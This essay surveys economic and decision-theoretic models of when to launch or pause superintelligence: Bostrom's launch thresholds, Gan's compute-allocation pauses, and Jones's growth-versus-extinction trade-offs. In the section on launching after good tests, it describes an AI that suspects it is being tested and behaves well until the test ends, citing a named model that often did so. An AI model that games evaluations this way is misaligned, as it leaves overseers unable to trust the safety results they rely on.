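Someone who puts the initial risk at 99% needs fewer than two more halvings than someone who puts it at 75%. The length of a sensible delay therefore depends less on the initial risk than on how long each halving takes. If safety research works roughly this way, Yudkowsky's case for a very long delay requires pessimism about the speed of research as well as about the risk of launching now.

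In Gan's main scenario, a company that spends 5% of its computing power on safety reduces all later hazard by 8.3% each month, which halves it in about eight months. Spending all of its computing power on safety would give researchers 20 times as much to work with, but they would learn only 2.7 times as fast because of diminishing returns. The hazard would then halve every 2.9 months. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times Gan's limit, which is a combined monthly risk of roughly 5% from three leading companies. Reducing it to that limit takes 5.8 halvings, or about 17 months with all computing power spent on safety.

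Gan's most cautious plan starts with a year in which all computing power goes to safety. The total supply quadruples in that year, so the company can then follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Catastrophe risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. The 8% assumes safety research is only 69% as productive as in the main scenario. If it is as productive as in that scenario, the risk falls to 2%, or the company can choose a plan that keeps the risk at 8% and reduces customers' loss to 4.1% of five-year value.

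### Judgements and measurements

Most of the important inputs to these results are guesses. Gan takes the 18-month period, the 75% risk and the fall to 40% from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. Gan then worked out that safety research would have to cut the later hazard by 8.3% a month for a one-year pause to produce that fall. A year of research at that rate leaves about 36% of the later hazard, so the total drops from 1.39 to 0.49. Running the existing models during the pause adds 0.02, and the new total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40% risk.

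The productivity figure is therefore derived from the AI Futures Project's guess and Gan's own assumption that its safety rules would have the same effect as a one-year pause. Gan chose other inputs for illustration, including the division of computing power, the diminishing returns to safety research and the equal split between state and step hazard. The growth of computing power has better support, because the amount used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Gan says that the scenario's numbers are judgements and that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

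So the 8% is not a forecast, and a company that followed this plan could not assume its AI was that safe. The model is more useful for showing what researchers would need to measure. If they could show that a year's work made the next generation of AI systems half as likely to escape control, we would learn more about the value of waiting than we would from another survey of opinions about extinction.

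### When a pause lowers the risk

A pause exposes people to current models for longer, but it also gives researchers time to make later models safer. Gan calculates that a short pause, after which development continues as it would have, reduces total hazard by *mA* − *w* per month of pause. Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the total hazard still to come and *w* is the monthly hazard of the model already running. At the start of the 18-month period, the reduction is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Near the end, the current model is very dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, so from about month 16, pausing with the usual spending on safety makes catastrophe more likely.

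An early pause can reduce the risk even if researchers learn nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company then moves faster through the later stages, when each month is most dangerous. In the scenario, a one-year pause at the start adds 0.03 to the total hazard during the wait and removes 0.20 later, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises that chance. This is the least convincing of Gan's results, because it assumes that moving faster makes no individual step more dangerous. People in a hurry usually make worse mistakes, and if hurried companies do too, catching up could add more risk than the pause removed.

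People who favour a pause also disagree about when to hold it. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project see advantages in slowing down late, partly because stronger AI could help with safety research. Gan compares starting dates for a one-year pause that shifts computing power from capability research to safety.

| Does safety research become more productive as AI improves? | Share of early safety knowledge lost by the end | Best time to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
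|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | At once | 15% | 15% |
| Yes, threefold | None | At once | 15% | 15% |
| No | Half | Month 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Yes, threefold | Half | Month 9 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting leaves the models in between less protected, so a threefold rise in productivity justifies it only if much of what researchers learn early also stops being useful. This is quite plausible, since reading a model's written reasoning worked better as a safety method on earlier models than it does on the newest ones. Even then, starting the pause in the best month instead of the first lowers the risk by only three percentage points, while pausing at all lowers it by about 45.

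Starting late also makes a misjudged date more dangerous. At full speed, three-quarters of the hazard in Gan's scenario falls in the last three months, so people who planned to pause just before the dangerous part could easily pause too late. On these numbers, people who are unsure of the right date should start early. The case for starting early would be weaker if stronger AI made safety research thirty times as productive instead of three, or if the danger continued after AI had overtaken the top experts. The main scenario assumes the danger ends at that point. The model also assumes that companies follow the rules and that the first AI models in the period are fairly safe to keep running.

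In the first row of the table, a year's pause cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, a rate of safety progress of 80%. With the usual spending on safety, the rate is 47%. Both are far above the 2% implied by McAleese's guesses, but McAleese was thinking of safety research as it was in 2022. Gan's year begins once AI can do all the programming, and in the more ambitious version the company then gives at least half its computing power to safety. If both guesses are roughly right, a year's delay lowers the risk far more when researchers have such AI than it would have in 2022.

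## Calculate the break-even risk and the best launch date

We can calculate how much risk is worth taking, and when to launch, from estimates of the benefit, the risk and the harm from waiting. Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one, and counts only the years that people now alive would live.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, people now alive would live another 40 years on average. He gets this by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounding. After a successful launch, he assumes they would live another 1,400 years on average, which is how long they would live if everyone had the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties. Between 0.05% and 0.08% of such people in rich countries die each year, mostly from accidents and other external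 causes. With an average of 1,400 years, half of all people would still die within about 970 years, and a few would live for several thousand.

If *x* is the probability of catastrophe, launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives them 40. The two are equal when *x* = 1 − 40/1,400, so the break-even risk is 97%. If superintelligence did not affect ageing and added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The break-even risk is higher if life after the launch is also better.

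| Average remaining life after success | Same quality as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Most of the difference between the rows depends on whether superintelligence could stop ageing. But even a small chance of success produces a high break-even risk. Someone who sees a 10% chance of 1,400 years of life and a 90% chance of 60 expects 194 years on average, which gives a break-even risk of 79%.

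Bostrom offers some support to readers who find 97% absurd. He replied to one of them that calling such a risk "acceptable" on this basis would risk being highly misleading. The figure is the risk at which two averages are equal. It doesn't account for how people feel about gambling with their lives, how the gains would be shared, or the option of launching later.

### Choosing a date

To find the best date, Bostrom gives people a constant hazard rate of *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year, before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year, after a successful one. The catastrophe probability starts at *p*₀ and falls by the same fraction each year as safety research advances. If that fraction is 10%, the equivalent continuous rate is *r* = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the probability after *t* years is *p* = *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Someone alive today can then expect this many more years if the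 launch happens at time *t*:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*)/*m*₁

The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

The best date is the one at which waiting slightly longer stops helping. Suppose everyone waits a little more. Per year of extra waiting, a fraction *m*₀ of people die, and each of them loses a (1 − *p*) chance of 1/*m*₁ years. In return, the catastrophe probability falls by *rp*, which is worth *rp*/*m*₁ years to each survivor, and people also live through the extra time itself. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

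*rp*/*m*₁ + 1 > *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁

Multiplying by *m*₁ and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

The right-hand side is the launch threshold. People should wait while the risk is above it and launch once the risk falls to it. Setting the derivative of *E*(*t*) to zero gives the same result. If safety research achieves nothing, *r* is zero and the threshold is 97%, as in the launch-or-never case.

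At 10% safety progress a year, the threshold is 0.0243/0.130, or 18.6%. If the risk starts at 5%, people should launch now. If it starts at 20%, they should wait about 0.7 years, and if it starts at 50%, about 9.4 years. With a 50% starting risk, an immediate launch would give people an average of 700 more years. If they waited, about 21% of them would die before the launch, but the average would rise to about 910 years because the launch would be much safer.

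| Yearly safety progress | Launch threshold | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

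Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years where this one gives 31. A reader of the online version reran the model and found that 14.3 is a misprint.

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety progress is slow but not negligible. If safety research is very fast, a short wait removes most of the risk, and if it is very slow, people die waiting for little reduction in risk. So pessimism about safety research can be a reason to launch sooner. Most people who fear superintelligence conclude the opposite, and this result depends on counting only people now alive.

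The same reader's calculations also show that the exact launch date has little effect on average remaining life. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, waiting 11 years instead of eight months reduces average remaining life by 10%, from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the probability of catastrophe at launch drops from almost 19% to about 6%. Anyone with even a moderate reason for caution that the model leaves out could therefore wait a decade and lose fairly little average remaining life.

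Another reader complained that the 1,400 years looked arbitrary and that a million would have favoured haste even more. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", but the choice hardly affects the date. Even if people lived forever after a successful launch, the threshold at 10% progress would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. With a longer life to look forward to, people lose more by dying during the wait, but they also lose more if the launch fails. The threshold would fall to 6.4% if a launch gave people only 60 years.

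Binder worked out the central trade-off in 2021 in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which Bostrom credits among earlier work. Binder asked how to maximise the chance that humanity survives, so the danger of waiting was the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. The best time to launch is when the percentage rate at which the chance of success is growing equals this background risk. If the background risk is *h* a year, the threshold is *h*/(*h* + *r*), which is Bostrom's formula with no risk left after success.

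The two models produce very different results because humanity is much less likely to go extinct in a given year than a person is to die. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and 10% safety progress, the threshold is about 0.9%, around a twentieth of Bostrom's. People who care mainly about their own survival would accept a far more dangerous launch than would be best for humanity's survival.

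### Impatience, better lives and diminishing value

Bostrom then adds a discount rate. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth only about 33 years of present life, because most of them are far off. The 40 years people would have without it are worth 18. A successful launch is therefore worth less than twice what people already have, down from 35 times as much, so the break-even risk for launching now or never falls from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, the discount rate is added to the denominator of the threshold formula, which lowers the threshold from 18.6% to 15.1%.

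A 3% discount rate is a severe test of the launch-or-never result, and many economists would think it too high for pure impatience. A person who applied it to their own life would value the year they turn 60 at less than a third of the year they turn 20, even if they were sure to reach both. But anyone who doubts that a life of 1,400 years is worth 35 ordinary lives will find the discounted version more believable.

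If life after success is twice as good, people lose more by postponing it, so the threshold rises to about 25%. A large enough gain in quality of life also reverses the effect of discounting. Impatient people would otherwise launch later, mostly to protect the years just ahead, but with such a gain they launch earlier because they want the better life soon.

This has a limit, because even an infinitely good future is worth waiting for if waiting raises its probability enough. With a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, the threshold cannot exceed 34%, however good life after the launch is.

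Finally, Bostrom assumes that each extra year adds less value the longer a life is. He makes the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling that length then increases the value by only 67%.

| Assumptions, with 10% safety progress | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
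|---|---|---|---|
| Years count equally | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life twice as good after success | 24.7% | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, and extra years worth less | 18–21% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

These adjustments partly cancel out, so the last row is much like the first. Another formula for diminishing value, in which people become more cautious as the stakes rise, gives similar dates.

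The power of 0.74 may understate how reluctant people are to risk death. Bostrom says few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. At a power of 0.74, though, a person would accept the coin toss if winning multiplied their remaining lifespan by about two and a half. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

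The estimate also has to extrapolate from lives of ordinary length to lives of 1,400 years, and over that range a small change in the power greatly changes the result. Without discounting or a quality gain, if the choice is to launch now or never, the break-even risk is 93% with a power of 0.74, 51% with a power of 0.2, and 30% with a power of 0.1. People for whom extra years lose value that quickly have good reason to refuse a gamble that others would take.

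### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The calculations so far assume that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks progress will jump when AGI first exists, because researchers will be able to study the system itself instead of guessing at its design from weaker ones, and because the system can help them. He expects progress to slow again once they have made the easiest discoveries. In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately and research on it goes through four stages. The table follows a system that starts with a 50% probability of catastrophe. The thresholds come from applying the formula to each stage, assuming a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after success, and no diminishing value.

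| Stage | Length | Yearly safety progress | Risk at the end of the stage | Launch threshold during the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% | 3% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% | 12% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% | 37% |
| Long tail | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly | 53% |

While progress is fast, the threshold is low and waiting is clearly worthwhile. After 1.3 years, researchers have nearly halved the risk, to 26%. Progress then slows sharply and the threshold jumps to 37%, which is above the risk, so it is time to launch. Because the threshold moves in steps, many of Bostrom's best pauses last exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which one stage of progress ends and the next begins. He chose the lengths of these stages for illustration. If progress slowed more gradually, the best launch dates would be more evenly spread.

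This early burst of progress is why Bostrom advises hurrying to AGI and pausing only then ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In one variant of his model, AGI is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and people can speed up AGI's arrival. If the initial risk is 50%, their best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. If the initial risk is 80%, they should launch about two years after the original five-year date.

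Hurrying looks attractive here partly because, in the model, the pause is guaranteed. Five years of research at 5% a year lower the risk by the same amount whether they come before AGI exists or after the fast stages. So reaching AGI early does no harm and gives people the choice of an earlier launch. But if they hurry to AGI and then can't pause, they launch with a 50% risk instead of 26%. Hurrying is therefore a good plan only for people who are confident that they and their competitors will pause once they reach AGI.

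An AI that has been built but not fully deployed can also do damage. In Gan's model, every month of running a powerful AI carries some danger, so waiting five years after AGI exists would be riskier than waiting five years before. Bostrom partly accounts for this by testing a higher death rate during the pause, but his main results leave it out. The case for hurrying therefore depends on whether access to the real system speeds up safety research enough to outweigh the danger of keeping it running.

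Researchers can also make a launch safer without moving the date. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers an AI company that shifts computing power from paying customers to safety research while its work on stronger AI continues at full speed. If the company does most of this early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a lower starting estimate. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of their AI services over the 18 months. These numbers rest on the same guesses as Gan's other scenarios. But if they are even roughly right, companies can reduce the risk with little loss to customers and no extra deaths from waiting, and they should do so before anyone argues about a delay.

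### Launching when the tests look good

A fixed launch date is a poor plan if researchers will learn more along the way. Bostrom therefore considers people who don't know the probability of catastrophe when AGI first exists. They treat 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% as equally likely. They run a test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. The chance that a system fails the test equals its probability of catastrophe, so a system with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time.

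One test can change researchers' beliefs about the risk a great deal. At the start, the average of the seven possible risk levels is 50%. If researchers could run a test then, a pass would lower the average to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. Further tests narrow the estimate, although they can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

The best policy is then a rule for when to stop waiting, with a system launched earlier if it keeps passing tests and later if it keeps failing them. In the four-stage scenario, testing lengthens the wait from 3.9 years to an average of 5.05 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the third stage is 10% a year instead of 5%, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to an average of 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are still better off, because they spend less time waiting to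 launch systems that were probably safe all along. In both cases the gain is about 3% of the total value, which is small partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent and rather weak tests.

The tests may be less informative than Bostrom assumes. He has dangerous systems failing at a rate that reflects their danger, but a capable one that suspects it is being tested, as Claude Mythos 5.2 often did, might behave well until the test is over. If half of the failures became passes for this reason, a pass would lower the estimated risk from 50% to only 40%, instead of 20%, and people who relied on the 20% figure would launch much too early. Until researchers can rule out this kind of deception, a good test result is a weak reason to shorten a delay.

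### If the wait becomes safer or more dangerous

The harm from waiting also depends on how many people die during the pause. If systems just short of AGI made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate to 5% a year, the best pause in the four-stage scenario would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6 for a starting risk of 80%. For a starting risk of 50%, it would stay at 1.3 years, because the fast early progress would still justify the wait.

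An anti-ageing breakthrough would lengthen the pause. Bostrom tries the extreme case in which medicine achieves the 1,400-year lifespan without a launch.

| Starting risk | Usual death rate, 3% discount rate | Anti-ageing breakthrough, 3% discount rate | Anti-ageing breakthrough, 1.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
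| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

Hardly anyone is dying in the last two columns, so the remaining urgency comes from impatience for a better life. Without the discount rate and the gain in quality, *m*₀ would equal *m*₁ and the threshold would be zero, so people who already expected to live 1,400 years would have no reason to accept any risk.

One of Bostrom's readers objected that he calculates the effect of a breakthrough in longevity medicine without estimating how likely it is. The objection is fair, because a decent chance of one within 20 years would make waiting more attractive today. Bostrom told another reader that technical progress in the field has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. A large breakthrough soon looks unlikely based on the evidence from ageing research, so the possibility shouldn't change the best launch date much.

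Brain preservation would have a similar effect because it would make some deaths reversible. If everyone who died had a 10% chance of revival, the threshold in the basic model would fall from 18.6% to about 17%. Very few people arrange to have their brains preserved, so the effect is currently close to zero.

### Correcting the death rate for age

The weakest part of the timing model is its constant death rate. It implies that 2.5% of people now alive, or about 205 million, die each year, while the true figure is 0.75%. Bostrom gives everyone roughly the death rate of a person in their early seventies, instead of putting most deaths late in life.

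This doesn't affect the launch-or-never calculation, which uses only the average, but it matters a lot for a short delay because it more than triples the number of people who die while waiting. Readers who commented on Bostrom's online version didn't raise this point directly, though one came close by complaining that the paper takes the viewpoint of "a 60+ year old with cancer and no family."

The correction below is a new calculation and not one of Bostrom's results. Let *h* be the share of people now alive who die in a year. The argument about waiting slightly longer works exactly as before with *h* in place of *m*₀, provided that everyone who survives to a successful launch can expect the same 1,400 years, whatever their age. The threshold becomes

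(*h* − *m*₁)/(*h* + *r*)

With *h* = 0.0075 and 10% safety progress, the break-even risk is 0.0068/0.113, or about 6.0%, instead of 18.6%. People deciding whether to launch now should therefore accept only about a third of the risk that Bostrom's basic model allows.

The threshold rises over time because people now alive will age and more of them will die each year. A simple way to include this is to start *h* at 0.75% and raise it by 3.7% a year, which keeps average remaining life at 40 years. After ten years, *h* is about 1.1% and the threshold is about 8.7%. The best waiting times are then as follows.

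| Starting risk | 10% safety progress, constant death rate | 10% safety progress, rising death rate | 50% safety progress, constant death rate | 50% safety progress, rising death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 0.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 20% | 0.7 years | 8.4 years | 2.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 14.9 years | 3.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 18.3 years | 4.6 years | 6.0 years |

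The change is largest for moderate risks and moderate progress. With a starting risk of 20%, an immediate launch gives people an average of 1,120 more years under either assumption about death rates. Waiting 8.4 years would lower the average to about 1,050 if 2.5% of people died each year. With realistic death rates, waiting raises it to about 1,200, because only about 7% of people die during the wait and the risk of catastrophe falls to about 8%.

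Even so, the correction does not support an indefinite ban. If safety improves by 10% a year, someone who starts at a 95% risk should wait about 20 years, compared with 15.5 in Bostrom's model. Faster progress still shortens the wait. Only people who expect very slow progress or count future generations should wait many decades.

Impatience for a better life also limits the effect of the correction. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after success, the correction lowers the threshold for launching now from 24.7% to 15.5%. It lengthens the best wait from zero to about two years if the starting risk is 20%, and from 6.7 years to about ten if the starting risk is 50%. Someone who accepts both assumptions still has a fairly strong reason to hurry, but much of that reason is enjoying a better life sooner, and less of it is saving people from death.

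Slow delivery of the cures slightly strengthens the case for launching now. If treatments take ten years to reach people, the deaths caused by a one-year delay occur ten years from now, when today's population is older. The break-even risk then rises from 6.0% to about 8.7%, which is still less than half of Bostrom's figure.

The death rate also varies widely between people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so they lose almost nothing by waiting another year, and their threshold is near zero. For someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year, the threshold is about 48%.

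The launch date can also shift because different people will be making the decision later. Even if everyone alive each year recalculated the best delay, the launch would eventually come as long as safety research kept lowering the risk, because the risk would fall below any fixed threshold above zero. But with realistic ages, recalculating extends the wait. People alive today grow older and more likely to die, while the population as a whole replaces its dead with children and keeps a low death rate. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress, people now alive would choose to launch in 8.4 years. If each year's decision instead counted everyone living at the time, with a steady death rate of 0.75%, the launch would come after about 11.4 years. People who want a limited delay for the sake of those now alive should therefore agree in advance what would end it.

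Accounting for rising death rates matters most when safety progress is slow. McAleese guesses that the risk is 50% and that safety progress is about 2% a year. With Bostrom's constant death rate, the best choice would then be to launch immediately, because the risk is below the 54% threshold. With rising death rates, it would be to wait about 15 years. For Gan's more ambitious pause, with a 75% starting risk and 80% progress a year, the best wait would be 2.4 years with the constant rate and 3.1 with the rising one, if that pace could last and if losing control of AI meant that everyone died. With rising death rates, McAleese's figures call for a much longer wait than Gan's, despite the lower starting risk.

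## Weigh economic growth against extinction

Nearly all the benefit in Bostrom's calculations comes from longer lives. But many people want superintelligence because it would make the world rich, which ordinary growth is already doing more slowly. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. The answer depends mainly on how much people who are already comfortable gain from more money.

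### How long to run the AI

In the working-paper version, Jones (2023) imagines a planner with an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, five times the average US rate over the past 150 years. Each year of running the AI carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The planner chooses *T*, the number of years to run it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that the growth and danger from all *T* years arrive at once, and that survivors enjoy the higher consumption from then on.

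If growth is *g* and the yearly risk is *δ*, consumption rises from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*) and everyone survives with probability e^(−*δT*). The planner maximises

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*)

where *u*(*c*) is the utility of living for a year at consumption *c*, and being dead counts as zero. Running the AI slightly longer adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more dollar. It also costs *δ* × *u*(*c*), the added chance of losing everything. The planner should stop when these are equal, which is when

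*u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g*/*δ*

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left is usually valued at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, *g*/*δ* is 10, so the planner should start the AI and run it until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. With a 2% risk, *g*/*δ* is 5, so the planner should never start.

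How long the AI should run depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones uses a standard utility function:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*), or *ū* + ln *c* if *γ* = 1

The constant *ū* sets the value of being alive, and Jones chooses it to match the American figure of six. The curvature, *γ*, describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if *γ* is 1, by three-quarters if it is 2, and by seven-eighths if it is 3.

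| Curvature (*γ*) | Best running time at 1% risk a year | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Jones considers yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%, and calls both numbers "completely made up". The difference matters most for people with log utility, who should run the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and not at all if it is 2%. Nobody can currently estimate the risk precisely enough to tell which of the two is closer to the truth.

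### A ceiling on what money can buy

A simpler gamble shows why curvature matters so much. If *c* is consumption relative to today's American average, log utility is 6 + ln *c* and utility with *γ* = 2 is 7 − 1/*c*, so both equal 6 at today's average. If someone with average consumption can multiply it for the rest of their life only by accepting some risk of immediate death, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − 6/*u*, where *u* is their utility if they survive.

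| Consumption multiplied by | Log utility afterwards | Highest risk worth taking | Utility with *γ* = 2 | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.69 | 10% | 6.5 | 8% |
| 10 | 8.30 | 28% | 6.9 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 12.91 | 54% | 6.999 | 14% |
| Infinity | Infinite | Anything short of certain death | 7 | 14% |

The two functions give nearly the same result for doubling someone's income, but they differ on vast wealth because utility with *γ* = 2 has a ceiling of 7. No amount of money can improve this person's life by more than a sixth, so it is never worth more than a one-in-seven chance of death. Log utility has no ceiling, and Jones finds the result in its last row unappealing. Many economists also use a *γ* above 1 for other purposes.

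This gamble still makes AI look too attractive, because it assumes that incomes would otherwise stay where they are. In a second model, Jones lets them grow by 2% a year without AI. Using AI now carries a single risk of extinction, and future utility is discounted at an effective 2% a year, which includes a 1% death rate. If AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the highest acceptable risk with *γ* = 2 would be

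1/7 × 1/(1 + 0.02/0.02) = 7.1%

The first fraction is the one-in-seven limit from the simple gamble. The second halves that limit because ordinary growth will eventually deliver much of the same benefit. If AI raised growth to 10% a year instead, the limit would be 4.9%. So a person who expects incomes to keep rising and wants only higher income from AI should refuse even moderate risks.

That conclusion applies to people who are already well off. Jones notes that poorer people have more to gain from higher consumption and should be more willing to gamble. But we can't use the function with *γ* = 2 to work out how much more willing. It falls to zero at a seventh of American consumption, about $5,700 a year or $16 a day, which implies that anyone poorer would be better off dead. The hundreds of millions of people living on less than $3 a day plainly don't think so. They have the best economic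 reason to want rapid change, though richer countries could also end their poverty with a tiny share of world consumption and no risk of extinction.

The ceiling also conflicts with Bostrom's assumption that life might be twice as good after a successful launch. If *γ* is 2 or more, money alone could not make the average American's life twice as good, so the improvement would have to come from something else. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, criticizes models like Jones's for leaving out much of what makes a life good, including health, security, relationships and control over one's own life. If superintelligence greatly improved these, Jones's low limits would no longer apply, but it could also make some of them worse while making everyone rich.

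### Longer lives raise the limit

Jones then supposes that AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
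| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With *γ* = 3, infinite wealth raises the limit by less than one percentage point compared with 10% growth, while halving the death rate raises it by about 25 points. The ceiling on utility matters less for extra years of life, because each one adds a whole year's utility instead of slightly improving a year the person would have had anyway. In Jones's model, a life at constant utility is worth 1/0.02, or 50 discounted years, at the old death rate and 1/0.015, or about 67, at the new one. That gain alone justifies a 25% risk of extinction. Years far in the future could also lose value, as in some of Bostrom's cases, but Jones allows for that only through the discount rate.

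The objection that incomes are already rising therefore addresses only the argument that superintelligence would raise consumption, which is weaker than the argument that it would reduce death rates. By Jones's formula with *γ* = 2 and infinite consumption, raising ordinary growth from zero to 3% a year lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 14% to 6% if AI doesn't affect death rates. If AI halves them, the same growth lowers the acceptable risk only from 36% to 29%. Medical progress would be a much better reason to wait, because if ordinary research were going to halve the death rate just as soon as AI, the acceptable risk would fall back to about 6%.

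Jones counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers reduce the risk, though he says delay may be best if waiting would allow that. Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends the model and adds a choice of how long to pause. Houlden corrected an error in the code in 2025, and the new results include cases in which a pause is optimal.

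### How much to spend on safety

If AI is coming anyway, the planner can still pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) begins with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual US GDP per person of $85,000.

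In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He then runs ten million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it is almost always zero, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. Jones places no value on future generations in any of these calculations.

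Spending 15.8% of GDP looks too high on Jones's own valuation of life. Over ten years it would cost about $134,000 per person but reduce each person's chance of dying by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to count the lost consumption as if it lasted one year instead of ten. With this corrected, the optimal spending under the same equations is zero for a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%.

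Jones's broader argument still holds after the correction, since many estimates of the risk are well above 2.4%. It also holds without the full model. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $8,500, which would be worthwhile if it reduced everyone's chance of dying by just 0.085 percentage points. But nobody knows how much that spending would reduce the risk.

### Growth as a way out of danger

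Jones's first paper assumes that the world without AI is safe from extinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) drop that assumption. If dangerous technologies already exist, stopping progress leaves people living with them indefinitely, while faster progress might bring safer times sooner. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high.

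Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set out the reasoning in an earlier version. Suppose all the danger is state risk, which is set by the level of technology, and the world has to pass through a dangerous period to reach a safe level. If that period lasts 50 years at a risk of 0.2% a year, the total risk is 9.5%. Doubling the speed of progress halves the period and cuts the total risk to 4.9%. If progress stops halfway, the danger never ends and catastrophe is eventually certain. If no safe level exists, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed.

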